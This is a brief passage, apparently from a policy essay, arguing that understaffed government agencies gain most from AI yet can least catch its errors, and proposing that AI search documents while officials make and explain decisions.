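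Perlman's objection is a good reason to judge each use of AI separately, but it does not remove the danger for government. An agency with too few staff has the most to gain from AI but the fewest people to catch its errors. Such an agency could let AI search documents while officials still make and explain the decisions, though checking the results would take some of the time saved.
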